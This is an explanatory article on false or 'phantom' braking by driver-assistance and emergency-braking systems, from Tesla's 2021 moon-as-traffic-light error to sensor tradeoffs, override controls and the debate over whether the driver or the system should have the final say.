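# Driver-assistance systems that brake for misidentified objects, and when a human should override them

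## The 2021 moon incident and the basic terms

Driver-assistance systems steer, brake or accelerate a car for the driver. They use cameras, other sensors and software to identify what lies ahead and determine whether the car should slow down. Sometimes the software makes a mistake and the car brakes for something harmless. Drivers commonly call this phantom braking; a plainer name is false braking. It occurs in ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, in cars that steer themselves under supervision and in cars with no driver at all. In each, it raises the question of whether the human's decision or the system's should prevail when they conflict.

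In July 2021, Jordan Nelson was driving his Tesla along a highway at twilight, with a yellow moon low ahead of him. The car's touchscreen, which shows the objects that the software has detected, displayed a yellow traffic light where there was none. In Nelson's video, the light seemed to come closer and pass, and then another appeared, according to Udayavani's *Tesla's Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021). Nelson posted the video on Twitter, wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down", and suggested to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that his team look into it. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) reported that a second owner replied with a video of the same thing.

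Accounts differ on whether the car slowed at all. Gulf Today (2021) repeated Nelson's version. *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light*, by Robitzki at the technology site Futurism, reported that the car held a steady 64 mph past all the false lights and put nobody in danger. When someone asked Nelson whether he could feel the car decelerate, since the speed on the screen did not appear to change, he said he felt only a slight hesitation whenever a light came up, not a firm slowdown (SlashGear, *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*). The car probably slowed too little to change a speed readout in whole miles per hour, though this explanation rests on one driver's impression.

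Robitzki also called the road "totally empty", which seems to be wrong. SlashGear noted other vehicles with their headlights on, and Udayavani saw a car ahead on the touchscreen. The other traffic matters because unexpected braking at highway speed endangers people in vehicles behind as well as those in the braking car.

NASA's *The Moon Illusion* explains that a low moon looks yellow or red because its light passes through more of the atmosphere, which scatters away more of the shorter, bluer wavelengths, and that dust or pollution deepens the colour. Conditions that week favoured this effect. In *Hazy Nights with the Thunder Moon*, his sky column for the US Naval Observatory, Chester (2021) put the full moon on 23 July, about a day after Nelson's post, and described it skimming the southern horizon while wildfire smoke hung over parts of North America. Strictly, a harvest moon is the full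 moon nearest the autumn equinox, and NASA's *September 2021* (2021) dates that year's to 20 September, but people often use the name for any big yellow moon, like Nelson's in July.

Other Tesla owners had reported similar misreadings, and the cars' responses varied a good deal:

- In 2020 a car took a roadside Burger King sign for a stop sign. It began to slow on a 40 mph road, then carried on. Tesla fixed the fault in a later update, by Business Insider's account, and the restaurant chain turned it into an advertisement, as Electrek reported in *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs*.
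- In April 2021 Andy Weedman found that his Model 3 kept braking on the same stretch of road. The cause was a stop sign printed on a billboard. His follow-up video showed the car going from 35 mph to a full stop, according to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps "Slamming on the Brakes" When It Sees Stop Sign*.
- In June 2021 a car drove behind a truck carrying traffic lights. The screen filled with lights, but the car never seemed to brake hard for them, as Futurism noted in *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*.
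- Owners also told of cars that took the sun for a red light.

A car can show the wrong object on its screen without responding incorrectly on the road. The truck caused many display errors but little incorrect movement, while the billboard made the car stop completely in a live lane. Nelson's moon incident was among the milder cases.

### What Tesla told owners to expect

These errors came from Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, a feature Tesla released in early 2020 as a beta, meaning an unfinished version for public use. It was part of Full Self-Driving, a paid package that needed a driver's constant attention despite its name. Owners had to turn the feature on themselves.

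In its current manual page, *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, Tesla still labels the feature a beta and tells owners that it attempts to stop at all traffic lights and "may also stop at green lights". The feature works only while the car is controlling its own speed or steering. It uses the forward-facing cameras and GPS data to slow the car for every light it detects, including those that are green, blinking yellow or switched off. The touchscreen shows a red line at the planned stopping point. To continue, the driver briefly presses the accelerator, which turns the line grey and returns the car to its set speed. If the driver does nothing, the car stops. Pressing the brake cancels the automation.

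The one exception at green lights is that the Tesla may follow a car ahead through the junction without confirmation from the driver. CleanTechnica reported this change in *Tesla Traffic Light & Stop Sign Control Manual Updated* (2020).

This default is deliberately cautious. Tesla treats stopping as the safe choice and makes the driver responsible for going. Business Insider acknowledged that it is arguably safer for a Tesla to recognise too many lights and signs than too few. But Tesla warns in the same manual that stopping at a green light may confuse other drivers and lead to a collision. It also warns that the feature may detect a light or sign that is not there and slow the car unexpectedly. The driver therefore needs to stay attentive in every case.

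Two details of the design complicate that remedy. Tesla intends its cars to stop at a yellow light when they have room to do so safely, so a car that had fully acted on Nelson's moon would have stopped on the highway. It is unclear why the car only slowed; perhaps each false light left the screen before the car could brake harder. At stop signs, the software ignores a tap on the accelerator until the car has stopped, because Tesla does not want its cars rolling through them. So a driver who met a stop sign on a billboard, as Weedman did, could not clear it with a tap while the car was moving, though a tap would clear a false traffic light.

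### What the human must do at each level

How closely a driver must watch the road depends on the kind of system in use. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard terms and sorts driving automation into six levels. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes them more plainly in *Levels of Automation*. The table combines both sources.

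| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive at all times |
| 1: driver assistance | Controls either speed or steering | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
| 2: supervised driver assistance | Controls both speed and steering | Watch the road throughout, catch what the system misses, step in at once |
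| 3: conditional automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| 4: driverless operation | Does all the driving in set conditions and reaches a safe state unaided | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5: full automation | Does all the driving wherever a typical human driver could | Nothing while the system is on |

The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay guide to the SAE terms, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Nelson's Tesla was a Level 2 car, as Jalopnik pointed out in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light*, so he was the driver throughout, even though the package was called "Full Self-Driving".

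The levels describe features, not whole cars, since one car may offer several features at different levels. They also describe what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, which may differ from what it does on the road, so a high level doesn't prove that a feature performs well. For example, SAE International still defines someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 system as the person expected to take over.

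At Level 3, the car tells the driver to resume driving by issuing a *takeover request*, which some regulations call a transition demand. SAE expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The system issues the request only if it detects that it has failed or is about to leave the conditions it can handle. A misidentified moon might not trigger a request, because the software has not detected a problem, and a Level 3 user who is reading a book has no duty to notice the error. At Level 4, the system must handle failures without the driver's help. If it cannot continue, it performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre* to bring the car to a safe state, such as pulling off the road or making a controlled stop.

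The user's ability to switch the system off also depends on its level. Under SAE's scheme, systems at Levels 1 to 3 disengage immediately when the user asks. A Level 4 or 5 system may delay disengaging. To reduce the risk of a crash, its designers may also prevent the occupant from taking over during a failure.

### Two kinds of automatic braking

*Adaptive cruise control* is a driver-activated system that holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead for as long as the driver leaves it on. It is a Level 1 feature by itself and part of Level 2 when combined with automatic steering. Tesla's version is Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, and the traffic-light feature is an addition to it.

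*Automatic emergency braking*, or AEB, normally stays on but brakes only when it calculates that a crash is imminent. SAE leaves AEB out of its definition of driving automation because the system intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's job. NHTSA therefore places emergency interventions at Level 0.

The moon error occurred in cruise control, whereas much of the regulation of automatic braking concerns automatic emergency braking (AEB). Rules and test results for one therefore do not apply directly to the other. A driver who distrusts cruise control can leave it off and lose some convenience, but disabling AEB removes protection against a real crash. Many cars have both, and a driver who feels an unexplained jolt may not know which system braked.

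### Naming the errors and the remedies

*False braking* occurs when a car brakes for a hazard that does not exist. A "hazard" here is anything that requires a driver to slow, including a red light or a stop sign. Braking for the billboard is a clear case. A Tesla slowing for a green light is less clear, because the software has identified the light correctly and the car slows by design, but the effect on the driver behind is much the same.

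The opposite error is a *missed hazard*, a real hazard that the car does not brake for. Jalopnik mentioned Teslas that had trouble recognising a fire truck parked in a traffic lane. Reducing one error can increase the other. Software trained to ignore stop signs on billboards might also ignore some real ones, a risk that Futurism raised in Weedman's case.

An *override* is a driver's action, by pedal, steering wheel or switch, that cancels or replaces what the car is doing. It can range from a tap on a Tesla's accelerator to braking and steering entirely by hand. A *handover* is any transfer of control between car and human, in either direction, such as a driver switching on cruise control or a Level 3 car returning control to the driver. *Takeover time* is the time between a takeover request, or a visible error if there is no request, and the driver's first effective action.

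SAE strongly discourages using the word "control" loosely, because engineers, lawyers and the public mean different things by it. A more exact term here is *authority*, the power to decide what the car does when the driver wants one action and the system commands another. A driver may have full authority but not use it in time.

### Two questions from one moon

Nelson may have overridden his car, but SlashGear could not tell whether he pressed the accelerator or the car sped up again by itself. Either way, he seems to have had strong reason to override it. He could see the moon, the screen showed him what the software had mistaken it for, and Tesla had told him that the decision to stop or proceed was always his. With the road ahead clear enough to hold his speed, a light press on the accelerator would have been reasonable. If the hesitation was as slight as he described, doing nothing would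 have made little difference.

A rule for overriding the car also has to cover cases less obvious than the moon. Suppose a car brakes hard on an unlit road and the driver sees nothing ahead. The software may have misread a shadow, or the sensors may have detected a pedestrian in dark clothes before the driver could. For the first second or so, the driver can't yet tell which. Advice to override the car whenever it is wrong doesn't help at that point.

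## How a car comes to brake for something that is not there

False braking seldom means a part has broken. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of disengagements, the occasions when a supervised test car left automated mode. Faults explained only 14% of them. Another 69% came from functional insufficiencies, which are design limits that particular circumstances expose. In these cases, of which Nelson's moon is a good example, the camera, computer and brakes all work as their makers intended, but the car still does the wrong thing.

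### From the sensor to the brakes

Most systems do the same work in roughly the same order, though manufacturers divide it differently and some merge several steps into one program.

The first step is detection. A camera takes images many times a second, and a neural network, a program whose settings come from training on many examples, marks the regions of each image that probably contain something relevant. It can mistakenly mark a shadow or a reflection, and it can miss a real object that blends into the background.

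The software then gives each region a label, such as car, pedestrian or red light, and a score for how well the label fits. The network matches patterns, so anything with the right colour and shape may get the label. *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light* (Schrader, 2020) describes a Model 3 whose software mistook the rounded letters of "Coop" on two petrol-station flags for traffic lights. The lights on the screen flickered between red and yellow as the wind moved the flags.

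The car must next estimate the object's distance. Radar and lidar measure it directly by timing how long radio waves and laser pulses take to return. With a single camera, the software must infer distance from cues such as size, perspective and shading. Leaf Jiang, who runs a company that makes two-camera distance sensors, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that an adult at 50 metres can look like a child at 25. Distance errors change when the car brakes. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a lidar-equipped car and gave its braking software wrong distances. Overestimating by 20% delayed braking on a highway by half a second on average, while underestimating made emergency braking 46% more frequent.

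Tracking links the detections in successive images so the software can treat them as one object and estimate its speed. A broken track can be dangerous. Ganiuly and colleagues recorded collisions in 27% of highway runs when the car ahead vanished from the simulated car's object list for more than 0.4 seconds. The braking software treated the returning vehicle as a new object and started its assessment again. A tracker that bridges short gaps can make the opposite error, keeping a false object on the list after the image no longer supports it.

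Some systems also check objects against a map, which can confirm a junction or identify a bridge. An outdated map can cause a system to register a traffic light that the highway authority has removed, or to discount a new one that its sensors have detected. The software then predicts where each object will go. A car may brake because its software predicts that a pedestrian walking towards the kerb will step into the road, when the pedestrian in fact stops at the kerb.

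Finally, the system uses a threshold to decide whether to brake. Emergency braking commonly relies on *time to collision*, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary car 30 metres ahead, this is 1.5 seconds. The simulated system braked below 1.2 seconds. Cruise control acts sooner and more gently, but a conventional design also works from a list of objects, positions and speeds, which may not show that a "traffic light" was originally a yellow disc in the sky.

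### The moon as a traffic light

Size explains part of the confusion. The moon spans about 0.52 degrees of the view, and a standard 30 cm traffic-light lens spans the same angle at about 33 metres:

distance = 0.30 m ÷ tan(0.52°) ≈ 33 m

Software that labelled the disc a traffic light and then calculated its distance from its size would therefore place the moon 33 metres ahead. The height can match too, because a light 5 metres above the camera at that distance appears about 9 degrees above the horizontal, a plausible position for a low moon.

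The resemblance ends once the car moves. At 64 mph, the speed on Nelson's screen, a car covers 33 metres in about 1.2 seconds. After half that time, a real lens would be half as far away and look twice as wide, while the moon would look the same size. A real light would also climb in the view, from about 9 degrees to 17 in the same 0.6 seconds. The moon is too distant to show this parallax, the shift in an object's apparent position as the viewer moves.

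Two further checks don't need motion. A map could show that the road has no junction there, and the system could search the image for the pole, arm or cable that holds up a real light.

A system might skip these checks, or give them too little weight, partly because a light's apparent growth as the car approaches is hard to measure at the distances that matter most. A comfortable stop from 64 mph, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 136 metres. At that range the lens is only an eighth of a degree wide, and over the next 0.3 seconds it grows by about 7%. In a camera that spreads 1,280 pixels across 50 degrees, it grows from about 3.2 pixels to 3.4. Software that waited for unmistakable growth would brake late for real lights. Parallax is also weak at long range, and bumps in the road add false movement. Maps omit the temporary lights at roadworks, and at twilight a lit lens may be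 visible when its pole is not. Since running a real red light can kill people, a designer may also prefer to have the car treat a doubtful light as real.

The moon's image cannot explain why the false lights in Nelson's video seemed to approach, pass and reappear. The software may have assigned each light a fixed point on the road, moved it closer on the screen according to the car's speed, and detected the moon again once the light had passed. If so, it made a tracking error as well as a classification error.

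The arithmetic may also explain why Nelson felt so little. Stopping within 33 metres from 64 mph would require a deceleration of more than 12 metres per second squared, which is beyond what ordinary tyres can manage. If the software placed the light that close, Tesla's rule for yellow lights would have allowed the car to continue. All of this is inference, because Tesla has not published the cause.

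### Bridges, metal plates and soda cans

Radar's false alarms come mainly from metal objects. Radar measures distance and closing speed well but height poorly, and a car approaches every stationary object ahead at the same speed. An overhead bridge can therefore return much the same echo as a car stopped in the lane. Software that ignored stationary echoes would avoid this error, but it would also ignore stopped cars.

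Toyota's *Defect Information Report* (2015) describes a 2014 Avalon that braked automatically and was hit from behind by another vehicle. Toyota's engineers visited the site and confirmed that the emergency braking system had misidentified a metal bridge gap as a vehicle the car was about to hit. The error depended on the car's angle to the road surface, which helps to explain why the same gap would not make every passing car brake. Toyota recalled about 31,000 vehicles, and dealers switched the system off as an interim measure.

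Nissan's *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019) describes similar braking at certain railway crossings and metal overpasses. The campaign covered about 583,000 cars, and Nissan's remedy was new software for the radar and driver-assistance units. The same radar echoes can evidently lead to different braking decisions, depending on how the software interprets them.

In a September 2016 post, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*, Tesla said it planned to let radar trigger braking without confirmation from the camera. According to Morris (2016), in *Tesla Shifting Autopilot from Camera to Radar-Based Sensing*, the change followed the first death of a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's supervised driver assistance. Tesla explained that a discarded soda can with its concave base facing the car could look like a large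 obstacle on radar. Its software would compare radar snapshots taken every tenth of a second to reject stray reflections.

Bridges were harder to handle because, where a road dips beneath one, the car appears to be heading straight for it, and by the time the slope changes it is too late to brake. Tesla had its cars record stationary radar objects and compare what the software would have done with what drivers did. If several cars passed an object safely, Tesla would add its location to a list of things not to brake for. Braking would start mildly and reach full force only at about 99.99% certainty of a collision. The list's obvious weakness is that a lorry could break down under a listed bridge, where the software discounts stationary radar objects. Tesla did not explain in the post how it would distinguish the lorry from the bridge.

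### Tesla's move to cameras alone

In May 2021, less than five years later, Tesla reversed course and began building Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America without radar, Electrek reported.

In a tweet quoted in Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot*, Musk argued that cameras deliver far more data than radar, and that radar had to add enough useful signal to justify the complexity of integrating it. He also asked, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, took up the question in a talk covered by InsideEVs, citing manhole covers and overpasses as sources of false radar readings. According to IEEE Spectrum, he also reported that the camera-only system clearly outperformed the old combination after training on more than 1.5 petabytes of video. Kilian Weinberger, a computer-vision researcher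 at Cornell, added in the same article that cameras are cheap enough to put in every car, and that every car sold can then collect training data.

Critics answered that cameras struggle in low light, glare and bad weather, where radar does well, as Just Auto noted. A camera-only car also has no independent measurement to catch a visual error. Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich told IEEE Spectrum that three different sensors are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns an alleged failure of Tesla's software to detect that poor visibility had degraded its performance and to warn the driver.

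Musk's question is fair, and Hanselaar and colleagues concede its premise. Disagreement between two different sensing systems can reveal that something is wrong, but not which system is mistaken, because neither has direct access to the truth. Removing radar ends the disagreement without showing which system was right. It eliminates false alarms from bridges, but it also leaves the software with no radar reading to contradict the camera when a shadow looks solid.

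There is some evidence that Tesla's switch to cameras made unexpected braking more common. Complaints of sudden slowing in 2021 and 2022 Teslas rose from late 2021. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) found that Tesla's data partly matched the timing of the switch. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Tesla released software in February and March 2022 that targeted the problem, and reports later declined. However, the agency named no technical cause, and recalls and press coverage also influenced when people complained.

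The lack of radar is a poor explanation for why a Tesla would mistake the moon for a traffic light. Teslas also mistook a Burger King sign and the Coop flags for road signals in 2020, before the company dropped radar. The systems misread camera images, and radar cannot read a sign or detect the colour of a light.

Newer software changes which steps can fail. In 2025 Tesla updated Smart Summon, a feature that moves a car without anyone in the driver's seat, with a network that estimates which parts of the surrounding space are filled. Tesla later added object detections from a separate network, according to Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026). An occupancy network can register an obstacle without naming it, which should help with odd shapes that fit no label. In principle it could also show that a detection caused by the moon is false, since there is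 nothing solid 33 metres ahead. But knowing which space is filled doesn't help the car tell whether a real lamp is red or whether a real stop sign belongs to a billboard.

Other recent systems train one network to turn camera images into driving, largely by imitating people. People do not brake for the moon, and such a network may learn from their examples that motorways have no traffic lights. But when the car brakes for nothing, engineers may no longer have a separate label or distance to inspect. Rare scenes also remain difficult. In 2021, IEEE Spectrum quoted Weinberger as saying that more data brings diminishing returns, because some cases are unique and nobody can train for them. Driving software has improved a great deal since then, but his point applies to any finite set of examples.

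### Why fewer false alarms mean more missed hazards

Suppose the software gives every object a danger score, and the car brakes when the score passes a threshold. Real hazards score higher on average than harmless objects, but a sharp shadow may still score higher than a pedestrian in dark clothes. Raising the threshold therefore prevents some false braking but makes the car miss more real hazards, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires changing the sensors or the software.

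The rarity of real emergencies makes the choice much harder. The table shows why with invented numbers. In it, a car meets 100,000 harmless objects for every real hazard, and scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. On average, hazards score three standard deviations higher than harmless objects with the ordinary sensor and five higher with the better one.

| Sensor and threshold | False alarms per real hazard | Real hazards missed |
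|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sensor, low threshold | about 2,300 | 16% |
| Ordinary sensor, medium threshold | 135 | 50% |
| Ordinary sensor, high threshold | 1 | 90% |
| Better sensor, same high threshold | 1 | 23% |

No driver would tolerate a car that braked for nothing 135 times before each real emergency. Unless the sensor improves, cutting that to one false alarm per emergency means missing most hazards. Real systems do far better because they combine many images and sensors, but they still face the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed hazards.

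A designer also sets the braking threshold by choosing how to combine two sensors. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm for one harmless object in 1,000 and misses 5% of hazards, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both detect a hazard, false alarms fall to one in a million, but the car misses nearly 10% of hazards. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, misses fall to 0.25%, but false alarms nearly double.

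Tesla's emergency braking in 2016 required agreement between radar and camera. That May, a Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the driver, and the system neither warned him nor braked. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains that manufacturers designed their object classifiers to avoid false braking. Tesla's camera software was trained mainly on the rear ends of vehicles, so it did not classify the side of a trailer as a true target, and its radar was set up to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. None of the dozen manufacturers the agency asked had designed their systems to brake for crossing vehicles. An earlier industry project had given the risk of more false activations as one reason. NHTSA found no defect. The system missed the lorry partly because it was designed to avoid false braking.

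Pollefeys observed that emergency braking that supports an attentive driver can still be acceptable if it misses an occasional pedestrian, whereas a car in full control has a margin for error of fractions of a percent.

### Waiting for another look

Many false objects appear only briefly, so a system can reduce false alarms by waiting to see whether an object persists. Ganiuly and colleagues tested this in their simulations. They first ran six traffic scenarios 120 times each without errors. The car braked hard in 6.1% of those runs, always for a real hazard. They then added false obstacles to the object list and repeated the scenarios.

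On the highway, the phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. In 72.6% of those cases, it had lasted less than 0.3 seconds, which is less time than a driver would need to react. In 38.7% of the affected runs, the following gap dropped below 1.2 seconds, which raises the risk of a rear-end crash. Because the researchers supplied the false obstacles, the 41.8% shows how easily a simple controller turns a momentary error into a hard stop, not how often cars brake falsely on real roads. Their figures for braking force are less dependable, because they put the error-free maximum at 6.0 metres per second squared in one place and report some error-free braking above 6.5 in another.

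Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. The researchers then added a limit on sudden changes in braking and a cautious slowdown whenever detections became unstable. With all three safeguards, collisions across all the scenarios fell by 68.9%, but false emergency braking fell by 54.1%, less than with the three-frame rule alone.

Waiting before braking has a downside, which Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) measured more directly in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*. They designed a backup braking system with its own lidar, separate from the software that normally drives the car. It scans ten times a second and generally brakes only after two or three consecutive scans indicate danger, though an object that is already very close and blocks much of the path can trigger it at once.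 They simulated 200,000 encounters with a braking car ahead and another 200,000 with a small, pedestrian-sized object crossing the path, all at 3 to 30 km/h.

The system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with the car ahead, or 0.05%. This part of the test is a poor measure of false alarms, because only 18 of the encounters were harmless. In the crossing cases, the system braked unnecessarily in 1.12% of harmless encounters and missed 24.2% of avoidable collisions. Pan and colleagues accept those misses because the main driving software should handle any crossing it can detect in time. Missing about a quarter of avoidable collisions would be hard to justify on a car without that software.

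The false alarms in these simulations also differ from Nelson's. Every object was real, and a stop counted as unnecessary if the object would have cleared the path anyway. The simulations included no car behind, so the finding that no intervention caused a collision does not account for rear-end collisions, the main danger of false braking. Speed matters too, because in the roughly 0.3 seconds that three scans take, a car travels 2.5 metres at 30 km/h and 8.6 metres at 64 mph.

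Waiting for repeated detections also does not correct an error that recurs in every image. It helps when errors occur independently from one image to the next. The moon, the stop sign on Weedman's billboard and the metal in Toyota's bridge were there in every frame, so a car could wait for thirty scans and still brake for any of them.

### Braking earlier and more gently

Another approach is to make each false alarm less harmful. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) proposes this on behalf of Mobileye, which supplies cameras and software for driver assistance. The paper argues that emergency braking is so abrupt that manufacturers must keep false alarms extremely rare, and that their systems miss some hazards as a result. If the car braked earlier and more gently, a false alarm would do less damage, and designers could set a lower threshold for braking.

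They also object to using time to collision as a measure. If one car is travelling at 10 metres per second behind another at 9.99, the gap closes so slowly that a system with a two-second threshold would not start emergency braking until the cars were 2 centimetres apart. If the front car braked suddenly, the system would have no time to respond.

Their alternative asks whether the rear car could still stop if the front car braked as hard as one can reasonably expect. The safe distance is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's. As soon as the gap is smaller than that, the rear car begins to brake, with a limit on *jerk*, the rate at which braking force builds up. If a car starts from a steady speed, the speed it has lost after *t* seconds of this build-up is:

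speed lost = ½ × jerk × *t*²

With a jerk limit of 2 metres per second cubed, a false alarm lasting 0.3 seconds would slow the car by 0.09 metres per second, about 0.2 mph, which the driver behind would hardly notice. Full emergency braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, if it took hold at once, would slow the car by 2.25 metres per second, or 5 mph, in the same time, and the driver behind might have to react.

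Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that the system could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes with existing sensors. The estimate is a calculation by a company that sells such systems, and the researchers report no road trial to support it. They expect most drivers to accept mild interventions, and would let the rest turn the system off.

Drivers may not tolerate gentler braking, because the more gently a car brakes, the sooner it has to start. Suppose two cars are travelling at 64 mph and the front one can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the rear car builds up to 4 metres per second squared at the gentle rate above, it needs a gap of about 79 metres, or 2.8 seconds. If it can build up to 6 metres per second squared with a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed, it needs about 34 metres, or 1.2 seconds. In heavy traffic, where many people follow at about one second, the gentler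 version would spend much of the time braking for cars that are really there but pose no immediate danger.

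## The view that the driver should have the last word

Better sensors and thresholds make false braking rarer but don't eliminate it, so someone has to decide what happens when a car slows down for no reason. One long-standing view is that the driver should decide. On this view, a car may warn, slow down or even brake hard by itself, but the driver must always be able to cancel what it is doing.

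People who hold this view argue that the driver may know things the system does not. Nelson knew that the yellow disc was the moon. Another driver may have just seen a lorry ten metres behind in the mirror, which a system that senses only what is ahead cannot take into account. Drivers also read each other's intentions. BRAIBE's *Analyse van de Veiligheidsrisico's van Adaptive Cruise Control in Vrachtwagens* (2025), a Dutch analysis of cruise control in trucks, gives the example of a car that cuts in just ahead of a truck. An experienced trucker may guess that the motorist is in a hurry and will pull away, and so only lift off the accelerator, while the system detects only a vehicle that is too close.

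Suppose the truck is travelling at 80 km/h with a two-second gap, or 44 metres, and the car enters 15 metres ahead, travelling 3 metres per second faster. If the trucker does nothing, the gap will return to 44 metres in about ten seconds. Cruise control that tries to restore the gap at once will brake anyway. AEB that works from time to collision should not brake, because the vehicles are moving apart.

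The driver also carries the legal duty. According to Autoblog.nl's *Verkeersspecialist slaat alarm*, the Dutch insurer DAS holds that whoever sits behind the wheel remains responsible and should have stepped in sooner if the system made a mistake. *Rijhulpsystemen (ADAS)*, a guide from the consumer association Consumentenbond, gives Dutch motorists much the same advice, and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to control their vehicles. The Dutch research organisation TNO uses a definition in which assistance systems take over speed or direction "subject to the responsibility of the person at the wheel". On this view, it would be unfair to blame drivers for braking they could not stop.

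Finally, a driver can often correct mistaken braking easily, though this argument is much stronger for cruise control than for emergency braking. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond, a car that cruise control is slowing at 2 metres per second squared has lost about 7 mph by then, and a light press of the accelerator restores it. A car in emergency braking at 7.5 metres per second squared has lost 25 mph in the same time.

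### What the pedals and the wheel cancel

The same action can have different effects in the two kinds of system. The table compares Tesla's instructions for cruise control that slows the car at traffic lights with Jaguar's instructions for emergency braking.

| Driver's action | Tesla, slowing for a traffic light | Jaguar, braking in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the accelerator | Lets the car pass a green light and return to its set speed | Cancels the braking, in combination with steering |
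| Presses the brake | Cancels cruise control or automatic steering | Can bring extra braking force if a vehicle is close ahead |
| Turns the wheel | Cancels automatic steering | Cancels the braking, in combination with the accelerator |
| Switches cruise control off | Ends the slowing for lights | Leaves emergency brake assist on |

In a Tesla, pressing the accelerator overrides the slowdown for one traffic light. The driver can press it as soon as the red stop line appears on the screen, and pressing early keeps the slowdown small. If the light changes to yellow or red before the car reaches the junction, the car may still stop, and the driver has to press again.

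A false yellow light may be harder to clear than a false green one. Tesla says the driver presses the pedal at a yellow light once the light has turned green again or the car has stopped. So when Nelson's car mistook the moon for a yellow light, a quick tap might not have been enough, and he might have had to hold the pedal down and drive past the false light himself. The false lights kept coming back, so he might have had to do this several times.

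Drivers are most used to reaching for the brake pedal, but it is a poor way to end a false slowdown. Pressing it cancels cruise control until the driver switches it on again, but also slows the car further. In an electric car, lifting off both pedals usually slows the car too, because the motor recovers energy from the car's motion. A driver with a lorry close behind should press the accelerator instead.

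Jaguar tells owners that once automatic emergency braking (AEB) has begun, they can cancel it by steering and pressing the accelerator, so that they keep full control of the car. Jaguar does not say how long the system then stays off. Pressing the brake signals that the driver agrees with the intervention. A related function, emergency brake assist, strengthens the braking when the driver makes an emergency stop behind a nearby vehicle. If AEB stops the car, it holds the brakes for only a few seconds, after which the driver must keep the car still.

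Trucks also differ in how the driver can override the system. BRAIBE lists the accelerator, brake, steering wheel and a button for Volvo. It lists both pedals, the steering wheel and the indicator for Scania, but only a button for DAF. The list may be incomplete, since BRAIBE drew on dealers' pages and a promotional video as well as manuals. But a driver who changes trucks can't assume that the same action will work in the next one, and has little time to find out during a false alarm.

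### Overriding once and switching off

An override ends one intervention and leaves the system ready for the next, whereas switching the system off disables it until someone turns it back on. A driver who overrides for two seconds is without automatic braking for only that long, rather than for a whole half-hour trip.

It also matters which system the driver switches off, because switching off AEB removes far more protection than switching off cruise control. In a Jaguar, emergency brake assist still works above about 7 km/h with cruise control off, even if the driver has also silenced the forward alert. According to BRAIBE, AEB is compulsory in new trucks in the European Union, and drivers cannot switch it off permanently.

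People who argue for driver authority don't always say which of these they want.

### What carmakers and truckers ask for

When carmakers commented on the US rule that requires automatic emergency braking in new cars, they told NHTSA that emergency braking at high speed takes authority from drivers. The rule calls for automatic braking at up to 90 mph when a crash with another vehicle is imminent, according to the National Law Review.

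There is a good physical reason to treat high speeds differently. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance a car covers during a swerve grows only in proportion to it. Take a stationary obstacle that a car can clear by moving 2 metres sideways. With sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the move takes about 0.9 seconds, ignoring the time to straighten up:

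swerving distance = speed × √(2 × 2 m ÷ 5 m/s²)

At 20 mph the car needs 8 metres to swerve and, at 8 metres per second squared, 5 metres to stop. At 70 mph it needs 28 metres to swerve and 61 to stop. Hard braking also uses up tyre grip that the driver needs for steering. So at motorway speed a driver can sometimes still steer clear when it is too late for the brakes to prevent a crash. This depends on an empty lane alongside and a driver who can manage a violent swerve, which many can't. The argument also supports letting the driver cancel AEB by turning the steering wheel, as Jaguar does, more than it supports leaving AEB out at high speed.

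The industry's public complaint was broader. John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, said in November 2024 that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and make cars more expensive. Two months later the alliance asked a court to review the whole rule. *Petition for Review* (Saharsky, Jones and Nguyen-Dang, 2025), filed by its lawyers, makes the request in a single paragraph that gives no grounds, so it doesn't show how much weight the alliance put on driver authority. NHTSA has since given major carmakers two more years, until September 2031, saying that the technology had not progressed as expected. That explanation is not a concession about who should be in charge.

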